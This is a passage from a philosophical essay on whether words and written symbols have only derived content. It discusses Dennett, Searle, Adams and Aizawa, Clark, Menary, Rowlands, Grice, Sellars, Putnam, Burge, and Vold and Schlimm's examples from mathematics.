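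He supports this with a story about a robot. You want to see the twenty-fifth century, so you arrange to hibernate until 2401 inside a robot that will protect you. You will be unconscious, so the robot has to find its own energy and make its own plans. It may need to form alliances with other robots, and one of them might persuade it to give up protecting you. It will need to monitor its own internal states, and it could tell others what it takes those states to mean. If no artefact can have more than derived content, this robot can't either, however sophisticated it becomes.

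Dennett then borrows Richard Dawkins's description of living things as survival machines for their genes. Natural selection designed us, in a manner of speaking, as you designed the robot, so if the robot's content is derived from its designer, ours is derived from natural selection. He concludes that a shopping list in someone's head has no more intrinsic intentionality than one on paper. The items on either list mean what they do because of their role in a larger set of purposes. According to *Intentionality* (1995), Dennett had argued in 1969 that computers have only derived intentionality, and he later extended the claim to humans.

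If he is right, thoughts and words don't differ in the origin of their content in the way the argument against words requires. The thought of 1410 would have derived content, just as a pencilled 1410 would.

### Realist replies

Searle replies that people who deny the distinction between real and as-if intentionality end up finding minds everywhere, even in a falling stone, which behaves as if it wanted to reach the centre of the earth. He also quotes a pharmacology journal that calls the gut "highly intelligent" and describes it as making decisions, and he challenges anyone to believe that this is the same as decision-making in the brain.

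We can describe a falling stone as if it wanted to fall, which is a problem for anyone who thinks that such a description is enough for a system to have beliefs and desires. Dennett's view is more selective. He thinks that biologists who ask what natural selection has favoured an enzyme for can see patterns they would miss in a purely chemical description. We learn nothing more about a stone's fall by saying that it wants to fall.

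Searle states his positive view in a 1982 exchange with Dennett in The New York Review of Books. He says it is a plain biological fact that brains cause mental states with content, much as the behaviour of molecules makes water liquid. He also argues that behaviour can't prove that something has a mind, since steam and electric locomotives can pull the same train at the same speed while working quite differently inside. That is a fair warning about the robot, but the comparison with water doesn't explain why a brain state is about horses and not schmorses, which is the question the vending machine raises.

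Dretske's reply to the robot story was more conciliatory. He told Dennett that a robot could acquire original intentionality by learning from its surroundings, but couldn't have it when it was first built. Dennett answered that if trial and error in one lifetime can give states content, trial and error over many generations should be able to do the same for innate states. This seems right, but it also helps the realist, because if learning can produce underived content, natural selection, which works in the same way, should be able to produce it too.

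Another realist, Tyler Burge, points out that psychologists routinely explain what people do by assigning specific contents to their mental states. Because these explanations work, he sees no good reason to treat the contents as useful fictions. Dennett replies that psychologists can assign such contents only by assuming that, for example, the visual system is well adapted to its surroundings. We interpret the vending machine by making the same kind of assumption, and sometimes more than one interpretation will fit.

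Dennett may be right that some contents are indeterminate. When a frog snaps at a lead pellet, there may be no fact about whether its brain state represents a fly or just a small dark moving thing, though it clearly doesn't represent a pond. A realist can accept this indeterminacy and still insist that the content the frog's state does have doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation.

### Three meanings of "derived"

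Part of the disagreement comes from the word "derived", which people use for different kinds of dependence. *Symbols, Computation* (2012), a book on computers and thought, discusses the ambiguity of "derived intentionality" and treats causal derivation separately from conceptual dependence. For the question about words, it helps to separate three meanings. Content is *historically* derived if an earlier contentful state helped cause it. It is *interpretively* derived if it depends on how someone interprets the item now. It is *conventionally* derived if it depends on a convention about symbols of that type.

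A shopper writes "milk" on a list because she wants milk, so the word's content is historically derived. It is also conventionally derived, because English speakers use "milk" for milk. But it doesn't depend on anyone's present interpretation. The word still means milk while the list is in her pocket, and if she misreads it as "silk" in the shop, she is mistaken about what it means.

The information in tree rings is not derived in any of these ways. Forty rings indicate about forty years of growth whether or not anyone has thought about the tree. A drought can produce an extra ring, and a person who then counts forty-one years is mistaken about the tree's age. The mistake is the person's, because the rings carry information, as the doorbell does, but can't misrepresent anything. They may not have content in the full sense, so being underived is not enough to make something a thought.

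A man uses a pebble on his shelf as a private code for the money he owes his brother. After repaying the money, he leaves the pebble there and decides that it now means the plants need watering. The pebble's content is historically derived because it came from his decision, and interpretively derived because he can change it by interpreting the pebble differently. No convention gives the pebble its meaning, unless one person's private decision counts as a convention.

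The last example is a remembered sentence. Someone hears "the museum is on 53rd Street" and later recalls it. The content of her memory is historically derived, since it came from a speaker who meant something by the sentence. It doesn't seem to be interpretively derived. If she had to interpret the memory before it could mean anything, her interpretation would need content too, and the regress would start again. It is harder to decide whether the content is conventionally derived, because a word gets its content by convention, but Adams and Aizawa suggest that a mental image of the word might not.

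| Item | Contentful cause in the past | Depends on interpretation now | Depends on a convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping list | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tree rings | No | No | No |
| Private code | Yes | Yes | No |
| Remembered sentence | Yes | No | Disputed |

Historical derivation is too common to distinguish words from thoughts. When someone works out that 47 × 30 is 1410, her thought of 1410 comes from her earlier thoughts of 47 and 30. Most of what people believe about distant places comes from what others have told them. If content were borrowed whenever it came from something that already had content, hardly any human thought would have content of its own.

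The three meanings also reveal a gap in Dennett's comparison between the robot and ourselves. The robot's states are historically derived, because an engineer with plans and beliefs designed them. They aren't interpretively derived, since the robot's owner is asleep and nobody else has to interpret them. Human thoughts have no such engineer. Dennett says that natural selection has no foresight and represents nothing, which he sees as an advantage because it ends the regress. But if derived content has to come from something that already has content, then whatever content natural selection gives us is underived. Without calling our content derived, Dennett can still say that what we think is sometimes as indeterminate as what the vending machine accepts.

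## Whether only underived content can be cognitive

Even if human thoughts have underived content and pencilled numerals don't, the numerals might still be part of someone's thinking. A house has parts that aren't houses, and a process of thinking might have parts that lack something the whole process needs. Excluding words from thinking therefore requires an argument that links underived content to being cognitive, which Adams and Aizawa try to provide with their mark of the cognitive.

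### What the condition requires

In 2001 Adams and Aizawa proposed two necessary conditions for cognition. The first is that cognitive states "must involve intrinsic, non-derived content". The second is that cognition works by particular kinds of causal process. For example, a computer that stored every sensible conversation in a table could pass for a person by looking up its replies. Adams and Aizawa don't count this as cognition, because people don't hold conversations that way.

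The first condition assumes fairly little. It doesn't require separate inner symbols, so a brain state could satisfy it by having the content that roses are red, even if no part of the brain stood for roses. Adams and Aizawa's 2008 book, also called *The Bounds of Cognition*, puts the condition in terms of representations. Aizawa (2010), in *The Boundaries Still Stand*, explains that these representations must have their meaning independently of other representational or intentional capacities.

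Adams and Aizawa also allow for parts with no content, such as a full stop at the end of a mental sentence. They realised in 2001 that someone might use this concession to count tools as part of the mind, and said that the answer would depend on the case. Clark, in *Memento's Revenge*, thinks the concession leaves their objection with no force. Adams and Aizawa reply that they had already used the condition against the Tetris example, where the process on the screen involves no underived content. The shapes on the screen are the blocks that the player has to fit together, not representations of them.

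The 2001 wording requires only that underived content be involved, but it is easy to read the condition as something stronger. The philosopher Neil Levy summarises the argument as saying that "anything that is genuinely mental must have intrinsic content", which sounds like a demand on every part of the mind. Some of the objections succeed only against this stronger condition.

### Reasons for the condition

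Adams and Aizawa rely mainly on earlier work by other philosophers. Dretske, Fodor, Millikan and Searle disagree about what gives thoughts their content, but none of them thinks it is convention. Adams and Aizawa also use a version of the regress argument against the view that all content comes from interpretation.

Their other argument is that working out a sentence's grammar involves content, though some psychologists of language think of it as a purely formal process. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", most people take "raced" to be the main verb and have to start again when they reach "fell". (The horse that fell is the one that somebody raced past the barn.) According to Adams and Aizawa, the listener has formed a hypothesis about the sentence and then revised it, and a hypothesis must have content.

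These arguments are good evidence that cognition involves underived content somewhere. But none of them is about a process that uses both brain states and written symbols, so they don't rule out written symbols being part of a cognitive process.

Menary finds it odd to mark the boundary of a science by what a few philosophers have been working on. He adds that Searle introduced the distinction between derived and underived content to attack the idea that thinking is symbol processing, an idea Adams and Aizawa accept. They can still use the distinction for another purpose. Menary's first objection is harder to answer, because psychologists can study memory without first asking where its content comes from.

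Menary also calls the condition a stipulation. If he were right, we could learn from it how Adams and Aizawa use the word "cognitive", but nothing about notebooks. However, they offer it as part of a theory that evidence could overturn. They think human cognition happens to stay in the brain but could have extended beyond the body, as digestion does in spiders that inject enzymes into their prey and suck out the partly digested contents. Aizawa doesn't much mind if others use "cognitive" more broadly, as long as there is still a legitimate science of the processes that typically occur in brains.

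The claim that processes with underived content occur almost entirely in brains is plainly empirical, but it is harder to say what observation would refute the separate claim that a process needs underived content to be cognitive. Adams and Aizawa compare their approach to the way biologists separated inheritance from infection. A disease that passed from a mother to her unborn child looked like the inheritance of an acquired characteristic until biologists learned that infection and inheritance work differently. If the requirement for underived content is meant to classify processes in the same way, it needs to group together those that work alike. We can ask whether it does this when a process contains both underived content and conventional symbols.

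### Diagrams in the head

Clark offers a case in which the conventional symbols are in the head. Someone solves a problem by imagining a Venn or Euler diagram, in which overlapping circles stand for sets. If one circle stands for musicians and another for Welsh people, the overlap stands for Welsh musicians. The overlap has this meaning by convention, yet imagining the diagram is clearly part of the person's thinking.

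Adams and Aizawa reply as they do about the word "dog". Even if the diagram on paper gets its meaning by convention, the image in the head may not get its content that way. Clark could answer that nobody would have such an image if the convention had never existed. Adams and Aizawa say this is at most a fact about history. Nobody would have mental images of cars if nobody had invented the car, but that doesn't make the content of those images conventional.

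They also give a reason to think mental content isn't conventional. To set up a convention, people must be able to pick out the thing that will carry the meaning. A community can decide that a yellow flag will mean surrender, because everyone can see the flag. But people can't pick out a pattern of brain activity and agree on what it will mean. Scientists instead have to infer what a person is thinking from what she says and does.

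This reason is more convincing for brain activity than for images. Someone who imagines two circles can decide that the left one stands for the musicians, and a minute later she can swap the circles' meanings. Adams and Aizawa ask whether a mental image of Abraham Lincoln could mean George Washington. It could in a memory game, if the player decides that Lincoln's face stands for Washington.

They might say that the image still represents Lincoln, and that a separate thought connects Lincoln with Washington. Similarly, the imagined circles might represent circles, while another thought connects them with musicians and Welsh people. But then the thinking includes an image that stands for musicians only because the thinker has assigned it that meaning. This is a problem for anyone who says that everything in a mental process must have underived meaning. Adams and Aizawa say they never held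 that view, and the weaker view avoids the problem because the process also includes plenty of underived content.

### A Martian with pictures of text

In his other case, Clark imagines Martians whose brains store exact images of printed words, as a scanner would, and who can later call up the images and read them. He thinks we would readily count the images as part of a Martian's memory even before the Martian called them up, although they are copies of conventional writing. He adds that some people with exceptional memories recall a passage by first recalling something like a photograph of the page. If the Martian's images count as memory, he thinks only prejudice in favor of what is inside the skull would exclude Otto's notebook.

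Justin Fisher used a similar example in his 2008 review of Adams and Aizawa's book. In his version the Martian, whom Aizawa calls Marty, remembers things by writing them down inside his head with a tiny pencil. Fisher thinks that Marty can clearly remember things and that the pencil is a detail of how he does it. Aizawa replies that one can either give up the theory or deny that Marty's pencil writing is cognitive, and that it is rational to keep the theory.

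Aizawa's reason is that Marty's memory doesn't work like ours. For example, people who learn a list tend to remember the first and last items best, and pencil marks wouldn't show this pattern. But this is a difference in causal processes, which fall under the second condition, and not in the source of Marty's content. Suppose Marty's pencil marks faded so that he forgot the middle of lists as we do, and his memory resembled ours in every other respect that psychologists measure. The remaining objection would be that he writes in a conventional script, and it is hard to see why that should matter to a psychologist.

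In *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark points out that it matters when we apply the condition. While Otto is reading his notebook, his brain contains plenty of underived content, so the process of looking up the address satisfies the weak demand. When the notebook is shut, its entries are only ready for use, but so are the stored images in the Martian's head.

Clark also argues that a part doesn't need every property that the whole needs. Even if every thinker had to be conscious, we shouldn't expect each part of a thinker to be conscious. This is right for many properties but not for all, since each part of a table made entirely of wood must be wood. To exclude the notebook in this way, Adams and Aizawa would have to show that underived content is a property that each part of a thinker must have.

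### The same content from a different source

Menary asks why the source of content should matter. A person might silently say to herself that the Harbour Bridge looks beautiful in the morning sun and then say it aloud, and both sentences would have the same content. Adams and Aizawa (2010) defend their account of cognition against Clark and Menary in *The value of cognitivism in thinking about extended cognition*. Menary reports that they concede there that derived and underived content differ only in how a representation comes to have its content.

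Menary thinks Adams and Aizawa must either deny that silent reasoning in English is thinking or accept that people can also think aloud or on paper. They can try to avoid this choice by saying that a silent sentence has underived content. Menary replies that this would just assume that a sentence has to be in the head to count as cognitive. His reply is a little unfair, since their remarks about flags and brain activity are an argument for treating silent sentences differently from spoken or written ones. But those remarks leave open whether a silent sentence is like the brain activity or like the imagined circles.

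Menary also says that the distinction between derived and underived content can matter only if the contents themselves differ, which goes too far. A perfect forgery looks just like a banknote but isn't money. Where a thing comes from can matter, but there has to be a reason. The origin of a banknote matters because people need to limit who can issue money. Adams and Aizawa need a comparable reason why the origin of content matters to cognition. A person adding 1410 and 282 gets the same answer whether she remembered the 1410 or read it off the page.

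### Whether the condition needs a theory of content

A test for underived content is hard to apply because there is no agreed theory of what underived content is. Menary says there isn't even an agreed account of what makes something a mental representation, and compares this to doing genetics without a model of genes. Adams and Aizawa mention several theories of underived content but endorse none. Aizawa explains that they mention these theories only to remind readers of a familiar project, and that they have published criticisms of Fodor's theory.

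Adams and Aizawa can identify underived content in easy cases without a theory of it. A thought about a tree has underived content if anything does, and a stop sign doesn't. Geneticists likewise traced genes through generations of fruit flies for decades before anyone knew that genes consist of DNA, because they could reliably tell when a fly carried a particular gene. But without a theory, Adams and Aizawa can't tell us whether a silent sentence or an imagined numeral has underived content, and those are the cases in dispute.

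Menary thinks that public language supplies some of the content of thoughts such as the one about π, and says that Adams and Aizawa admit this could be true. If it were, the strong demand would imply that a person thinking about π is using something that can't be part of cognition. The weak demand would not imply this, as long as something else in her thinking had underived content.

He also thinks cognitive scientists have already ignored the condition. In the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene's account of arithmetic, people start with an approximate sense of quantity, and learning number words and numerals makes exact calculation possible. Menary thinks this is decisive, because Dehaene is studying cognition and number words have conventional meanings. But Adams and Aizawa can accept Dehaene's results and say that the brain contains representations of the number words, and that these representations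 may have underived content, so the results don't show which description is correct.

### Fisher's counterexamples

Fisher also attacks the condition with ordinary mental states. As Aizawa sets them out, there are four kinds of state that seem to get their content from other representations:

- **Thoughts and experiences** get their content from perceptual states.
- **Some perceptual states** get part of their content from other perceptual states.
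- **Long-term memories** get their content from perception and short-term memory.
- **Imaginings** get their content from the perceptual states associated with them.

If these contents are derived, and derived content can't be cognitive, then remembering a friend's face isn't cognitive. Aizawa calls this the most compelling published attack on the idea, but he thinks it depends on an ambiguity. Derived content, in the relevant sense, is content that gets its meaning by convention, and the parts of the brain responsible for perception don't set conventions for what memories will mean.

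He illustrates the ambiguity with a Turing machine, a simple imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. People decide that a row of *n* ones will stand for the number *n*, and they program the machine to add a one to any row, so that it computes

S(x) = x + 1

If the machine starts with four ones, it finishes with five. In a sense, it has derived a representation of five. But the new row means five because of what people decided beforehand, and the machine's calculation only used that decision. Likewise, a mental representation might get its content from some causal relation to the world, and memory might then reuse it.

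The perceptual cases are harder. Suppose someone sees a cup on a table. To have the concept of one thing being on another, she may first need representations of the things that could be in those positions. If so, the content of her representation of *on* depends on her other representations. Aizawa admits that he needs to say more about this case, but thinks it is too early to give up on underived content.

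His trouble comes from using two definitions. If underived content has to be independent of all other representational capacities, the representation of *on* doesn't have it. If derived content is just conventional content, the representation of *on* has underived content, but so does a pebble that a man uses as a private reminder, because his decision isn't a convention. A better definition, between these two, would be that content is derived if someone assigned it, whether alone or by agreement with others. The pebble and the numeral 1410 would then have derived content, and memories and perceptions normally wouldn't.

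Fisher also complained that Adams and Aizawa never ask whether a notebook might satisfy one of the theories of underived content. Aizawa replies that they do. Since they think cognition could extend outside the brain, they have to allow that underived content could occur there too. But he says that giving underived content to ordinary notebook entries would be nearly enough to refute a theory, because such entries are a standard example of derived content.

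### Rowlands's criterion

Someone could accept all this about notebooks and still think that using one is a cognitive process. Rowlands (2009), in *Extended cognition and the mark of the cognitive*, gives a criterion that makes this possible. He says a process is cognitive if it meets four conditions:

1. It processes information, by manipulating and transforming things that carry information.
2. Its proper function is to make information available, to the subject or to further processing, that would otherwise be unavailable.
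3. It does this by producing in the subject a representational state with underived content.
4. It belongs to that subject.

The subject is whoever does the thinking, and a proper function is what something is supposed to do, given its history. Rowlands writes "if and only if", but he defends the conditions only as jointly sufficient, so something might fail one of them and still be cognitive.

He takes the first three from David Marr's theory of vision, which he chooses because it is a classic theory of a process inside the head. According to Marr, the visual system starts with a pattern of light on the retina and transforms it in stages. It first adds information about edges and textures, and then groups these into larger regions and boundaries. Each stage produces a new representation, which makes new information available to the next stage.

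Rowlands argues that the same conditions apply to a Peruvian official who keeps records by tying knots. A messenger without a system of records has to memorise each item, but the official only has to remember the code. When he ties a knot, he changes something that carries information. When he picks it up the next day, he sees the knot and forms a belief about what it records. This gives him information that he would otherwise have forgotten, which is what the knot is for.

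The knots have conventional meanings throughout. Condition 3 requires underived content only in the state that the process produces in the official, so he can use conventional symbols to reach that state. Similarly, in the written multiplication, the person writes 1410 and looks back at it when she is ready to add, which gives her a perception of the numeral and a thought about the number.

Rowlands counts content as derived if it comes from the person's other representational states or from social conventions. The content of the official's belief looks derived by this definition, because the belief comes partly from a conventional code. The official's perception of the knot may still be enough to satisfy condition 3. Alternatively, Rowlands could define derived content as content that someone has assigned. The belief's content would then not be derived, because people assigned a meaning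 only to the knot.

Rowlands added condition 4 because of cases like the reflecting telescope, which transforms one mirror image into another and lets someone see Saturn's rings. The process inside the telescope meets the first three conditions, but it doesn't seem to be anyone's thinking. Rowlands denies that a process must occur inside a person to belong to her, and he compares cognition with digestion. If doctors rerouted a man's gut through an external machine that supplied some missing enzymes, what happened in the machine would still be part of his digestion. Rowlands thinks a process belongs to someone if it is integrated into her life in the right way, but he doesn't explain what that way is. He says people who think cognition occurs only in the head have the same problem.

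Even so, the omission matters for words, because the pencilled 1410 could be well integrated into the person's thinking or could be more like the image in the telescope. The other conditions are easy to meet. Turning the page of a book meets them, because it rearranges something that carries information, is meant to make more of the text available, and leads the reader to perceive that text, but few people would call it thinking. So the criterion is too loose to prove that writing 1410 is part of a cognitive process, though it does describe how a process could include both underived content and symbols with only derived content.

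### Every component or some component

The claim that only underived content can be cognitive has two readings, and the argument against words needs the first:

- **Every component:** if a part of a cognitive process has content, that part has underived content.
- **Some component:** a cognitive process has underived content somewhere in it.

The first reading covers only parts that have content, so that a mental sentence can include a full stop, which has none. It excludes all words whose content is only derived. The second reading excludes a calculator running in an empty room, if its states mean something only because people designed it to do sums. It allows the pencilled numerals, because the person's brain supplies the underived content.

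One might try to exclude the numerals with the weaker reading anyway, by applying it to the page alone:

1. A process with no underived content isn't cognitive.
2. What happens on the page has no underived content.
3. So what happens on the page isn't, by itself, a cognitive process.

The conclusion follows, and Clark can accept it, since he agrees that Otto's notebook isn't cognitive on its own. To show that the page isn't *part* of a cognitive process, we would also have to assume that every part of a cognitive process is itself cognitive. The mental full stop and a chemical that carries a signal between nerve cells are both counterexamples. We could restrict the assumption to parts that have content, but that would just be assuming the every-component reading.

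Adams and Aizawa's arguments don't support the claim that only underived content can be cognitive. The theories of Dretske and others explain how mental states could have underived content, without implying that nothing else can be part of thinking. The regress argument shows at most that some content must be underived. Even if every representation psychologists have found in the brain has underived content, we couldn't learn from brains alone what happens when someone reasons with a page as well as a brain. Silent speech may also be a representation in the brain whose content is derived.

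A better argument for the every-component reading is that borrowed meaning needs a reader. The 1410 on the page contributes nothing to the sum until the person sees and understands it. On this argument, her thinking begins when she reads the numeral, which is only an input. But she would also have to attend to and understand a numeral she pictured, so anyone who counts the pictured numeral as part of her mental arithmetic can't exclude the written one just because she has to read it. She does need her eyes to read the written numeral, but that affects how she gets the information, not where the numeral's meaning comes from.

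So there is little reason to accept the reading that excludes words. The some-component reading is much more plausible, but it doesn't show that words are parts of thinking. O'Regan (2010) argues that both sides of the extended mind dispute accept that a mental state must have underived content, and that this condition doesn't settle whether something outside the head is part of the state or merely makes it possible. Adams and Aizawa can still argue from their second condition that paper and brains work too differently to form one cognitive process. But that argument would apply just as well to a notebook whose entries had underived content.

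## How public symbols and thoughts can share content

A driver reaches a bridge, sees a barrier across the road and comes to believe that the bridge is closed. A sign beside the barrier has the words "the bridge is closed". The vehicle of her belief is a state of her brain, and the vehicle of the sentence is paint on metal. They also have different origins, since she formed the belief by looking at the barrier and a council worker painted the sentence. But they have the same content, so if the bridge has reopened and the barrier and sign are still there, both are false.

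Being true in the same circumstances is a loose test of whether two contents are the same. "Superman is strong" and "Clark Kent is strong" pass it because both names refer to the same man, but someone who doesn't know this could accept the first and reject the second. On a stricter test, two contents differ if a rational person could accept one and reject the other. The belief and the sign have the same content on this test too, at least for a driver who reads English and knows which bridge the sign is about.

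Menary is right that a thought and a spoken sentence can share a content, and ordinary reasoning relies on this kind of sharing. Suppose a driver once read in a leaflet that if the bridge is closed, the tunnel is free of charge. She now sees that the bridge is closed and concludes that the tunnel is free. Her inference works only if "the bridge is closed" has the same content in the leaflet as in the belief she formed by looking. But the same content can come from different sources, just as two rooms can both be at 20 degrees when a radiator heats one and sunlight heats the other. So we can't tell from this whether the thought or the sentence got its content from elsewhere.

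### Explaining words by thoughts

One tradition explains the meaning of words by what people think and intend. In his 1957 paper *Meaning*, the philosopher Paul Grice asked what it is for a person to mean something. His answer, roughly, is that a speaker means that the bridge is closed if she intends three things:

1. Her hearer will come to believe that the bridge is closed.
2. He will recognise that she intends this.
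3. His recognising it will be part of his reason for believing it.

Grice used the third condition to separate meaning something from merely showing it. If someone gives Mr X a photograph of Mrs X being too familiar with another man, the photograph is evidence whatever the giver intended. A drawing of the same scene is evidence only if Mr X thinks the person who drew it is telling him something.

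David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969) helps explain how a sentence comes to have a regular meaning, as opposed to what a speaker means by it on one occasion. One of his examples is Paul Revere's arrangement with the sexton of a Boston church, who was to hang one lantern if the British came by land and two if they came by sea. The opposite code would have worked just as well. For Lewis, a convention is a regularity that people follow because they expect others to follow it, though they would have been content with some alternative if everyone had followed that instead.

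Lewis later treated a language as a function that pairs each sentence with the conditions under which it is true. Many such functions exist, and in one of them "the bridge is closed" is true just when the bridge is open. English speakers use the ordinary one because by convention they try to say only what is true according to it and trust others to do the same. This convention ties the sentence to the same condition that makes the driver's belief true, so the two share a content.

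On both accounts, words get their content from beliefs, intentions and expectations, which already have content. A common objection is that small children talk before they seem able to have intentions about what other people will recognise. Grice's defenders can reply that children join a practice that adults maintain, but then the children's words don't get their meaning from the children's own complicated intentions.

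Fodor thought that the thoughts behind words are sentences in a language of thought, which he called Mentalese. *Material Symbols* (Clark, 2006) quotes his remark that people who know a natural language know how to match what is said in it with Mentalese. On this view, the driver understands the sign by pairing it with a Mentalese sentence, and the English words have content only because people use them to express thoughts. Grice and Lewis need only contentful states of some kind, which don't have to be in Mentalese, and they leave open where that content comes from.

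### Explaining thoughts by words

In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Wilfrid Sellars imagines ancestors of ours who can discuss rocks, rivers and behaviour, and can say what one another's utterances mean, but have no notion of an inner thought. One of them, Jones, notices that people often act intelligently without speaking. A man might see a barrier across a bridge, say nothing and turn round. Jones suggests that something went on inside the man that was like saying "the bridge is closed". He teaches his neighbours to explain one another's behaviour in this way, and in time they learn to report their own thoughts without first observing their own behaviour.

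The story is meant to show that we understand what a thought is about by comparing it with what an utterance means. In Jones's theory, inner thoughts cause people to speak, and the comparison doesn't imply that speech causes thought. In the same way, physicists modelled the molecules of a gas on bouncing balls without supposing that balls produce gases. So Sellars's story is compatible with much of what Grice says, because words could depend on intentions even if people first learned to describe intentions by talking about words.

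For Sellars, the meaning of "the bridge is closed" lies in its role: what people see that leads them to say it, what they infer from it and what they do as a result. A thought has the same content if it has a corresponding role, so neither has to get its content from the other. But using words correctly seems to require understanding the rules for using them, and that understanding would already have content. Sellars answers that adults train children to conform to the pattern of correct use before the children can think about any rule. That may explain how each child learns, but it is harder to see how the first speakers learned without anyone to train them.

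### Leaving meaning to experts

Two thought experiments suggest that other people can help determine what a person's words and thoughts are about. Putnam, in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), imagines Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that the liquid in its lakes is a different chemical, XYZ, which looks and tastes like water. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the liquids apart. Oscar on Earth and his counterpart on Twin Earth could have been exact duplicates, with the same feelings and interior monologue. But Oscar's word "water" applied to H₂O, and his counterpart's applied to XYZ.

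That difference comes from the lakes, while Putnam's other examples are about people. He says he can't tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two are exactly the same. His word "elm" still applies only to elms, because he relies on other speakers who can tell the trees apart. He calls this the *division of linguistic labour*. Similarly, someone who wears a gold ring needs the word "gold" but doesn't need to know how to test for it. Putnam suggests that every linguistic community has some words that work this way, though "chair" doesn't.

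He concluded that "'meanings' just ain't in the head", but his claim was about words. He thought it absurd to suppose that his psychological state differed at all from that of a molecule-for-molecule duplicate. Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, extended the point to thoughts, in three steps:

1. A man has many true beliefs about his arthritis, such as that he has had it for years and that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles. He also believes that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. He gives up the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.
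2. Now imagine that the man has the same physical history, sensations and inner monologue up to the moment when he speaks to the doctor. The only difference is that doctors and dictionary writers in his community also apply "arthritis" to various other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh.
3. In this second community, the word "arthritis" doesn't mean arthritis, and the man has had no opportunity to pick up the notion of arthritis from anyone. So he doesn't believe that he has arthritis in his thigh. He has some other belief, which he expresses with the same words.

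Burge concludes that the man's thoughts differ in content between the two situations because his social surroundings differ, even though he is physically the same in both.

People who reject step 3 say that the man has his own concept in both situations, one that covers ailments of the thigh. If so, in the first situation he is wrong only about what a word means. His question about what else might be wrong with his thigh suggests that he was mistaken about his illness too, but a person who had merely misused a word might ask the same question. Putnam's ignorance of trees is harder to explain this way. If he believes that there is an elm in the garden, and his private concept of an elm would fit a beech equally well, then his belief should be true even if the tree is a beech. But in that case the belief seems to be false, because other people distinguish elms from beeches.

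### Depending on other people without borrowing from them

If Burge is right, his case can be turned against the claim that only underived content can be cognitive:

1. The content of the man's belief depends partly on how other people use the word "arthritis".
2. Content that depends on how people use a word is derived.
3. Nothing with derived content can be part of thinking.
4. So the man's belief that he has arthritis in his thigh can't be part of his thinking.

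The conclusion is absurd, because worrying that an illness has spread is an ordinary case of thinking. Anyone who accepts (1) must therefore reject (2) or (3). Menary rejects (3), using the example of π. The argument doesn't count against the weaker requirement that there be underived content somewhere in the process.

Someone who wants to keep (3) can reject (2) by saying that social dependence isn't derivation. Twin Earth gives this reply some support, because what Oscar thinks about water may depend on what is in the lakes, but a lake has no content from which his thoughts could derive theirs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* describes Burge's general thesis as the claim that most representational mental states depend for their natures on things that the individual's own characteristics don't determine. This could be true of perception in an animal that had no language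 from which to derive content.

The social case is less straightforward, because what doctors mean by "arthritis" does have content. In Burge's example, the difference between the two communities leaves no trace in the man, yet it seems to help fix the content of his belief directly. Adams and Aizawa could treat what doctors mean as mere history, like the invention of the car behind a mental image of one, but the comparison doesn't quite fit, because the invention of the car left traces in people's brains.

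A better reply uses the definition that counts content as derived if someone assigned it. Doctors and dictionary writers settled what the word "arthritis" applies to, but they didn't assign a content to this man's belief. His belief is about arthritis because he learned the word from people who use it for arthritis and is willing to let them correct him. Nobody has to interpret the belief for it to have that content, so the content is underived and (2) is false. The reply saves the strong demand, but anyone who gives it must accept that public language can help determine what people think.

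None of this shows that words are parts of thinking. Vold and Schlimm (2019), in *Extended mathematical cognition*, point out that what determines a content is a separate question from where its vehicle is. A birth in another city can make a woman an aunt without changing where she is. Similarly, other people could help determine what the man believes even if the belief itself is entirely in his brain.

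### Symbols that came before their meanings

Vold and Schlimm argue more directly, using examples from mathematics, that some symbols on paper have underived content. They accept, for the sake of argument, that anything cognitive must have such content.

With only the counting numbers, nobody can subtract 6 from 2. Bookkeepers avoided this problem by recording debts and credits separately, using ordinary numbers for both. Mathematicians wanted subtraction to work without exceptions, so they introduced the symbol "−4" for 2 − 6, with rules for using it, such as (−4) + 6 = 2. They came to think of it as standing for a number only later. They also had to start treating zero as a number, rather than just a mark for an empty place, so that subtracting a number from itself would have a result.

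The square root of −1 has a stranger history. The equation x² + 1 = 0 becomes x² = −1, and no positive or negative number has a negative square. Algebraists of the sixteenth century nevertheless began to calculate with √−1, which a writer of the time could dismiss as being "as subtle as it is useless". It turned out to be useful. Rafael Bombelli considered the equation

x³ = 15x + 4

The standard method for such equations gave him

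x = ∛(2 + √−121) + ∛(2 − √−121)

He found that if √−1 obeys the ordinary rules of algebra, the two cube roots are 2 + √−1 and 2 − √−1. In the sum, the strange parts cancel:

x = (2 + √−1) + (2 − √−1) = 4

This is correct, since 4³ = 64 and 15 × 4 + 4 = 64. Bombelli had reached a true statement about ordinary numbers using symbols that nobody could fully explain. Much later, mathematicians explained them as pairs of ordinary numbers with a special multiplication rule. Under this rule, the pair (0, 1), now written *i*, squares to (−1, 0).

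The last example is from geometry. For about two thousand years, mathematicians tried to prove Euclid's parallel postulate from his other axioms. Some of them, including Girolamo Saccheri, assumed it was false and looked for a contradiction. Every contradiction they found rested on a mistake. In the nineteenth century, Gauss, Lobachevsky and Bolyai became convinced that no contradiction existed, and others then showed how to relate the new geometries systematically to Euclid's.

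Vold and Schlimm argue that in each case the symbols came before the understanding, so they could not have borrowed their content from a finished thought. Mathematicians discovered the content by manipulating the symbols, a practice that Sybille Krämer calls *operative writing*. Vold and Schlimm compare this with a fictional gang whose members paint a tag on buildings and gradually come to rely on it as a mark of where they are safe.

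Adams and Aizawa say that numerals represent numbers because of social agreements and practices. Vold and Schlimm answer that convention can work in two ways. People can give an arbitrary mark a content they already have in mind, as with the word "dog", or they can agree on how to use a mark and let its content emerge from the use. Vold and Schlimm count only the first as derivation in the relevant sense. They add that saying convention disqualifies symbols on paper would beg the question, because nobody has explained how brain states get content without convention.

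The distinction is good, but it doesn't establish that the content is underived. The mathematicians understood more at the start than the argument implies. They could think of −4 as the result of taking 6 from 2, and of √−1 as something whose square is −1, much as a person can think of the tallest tree in Peru without knowing which tree it is. Saccheri understood the denial of the parallel postulate well enough to draw consequences from it, and hoping to refute a statement doesn't make it meaningless. Mathematicians also chose the rules for the new symbols. If the content comes from the rules, choosing the rules is close to assigning the content, even if nobody foresaw all the consequences.

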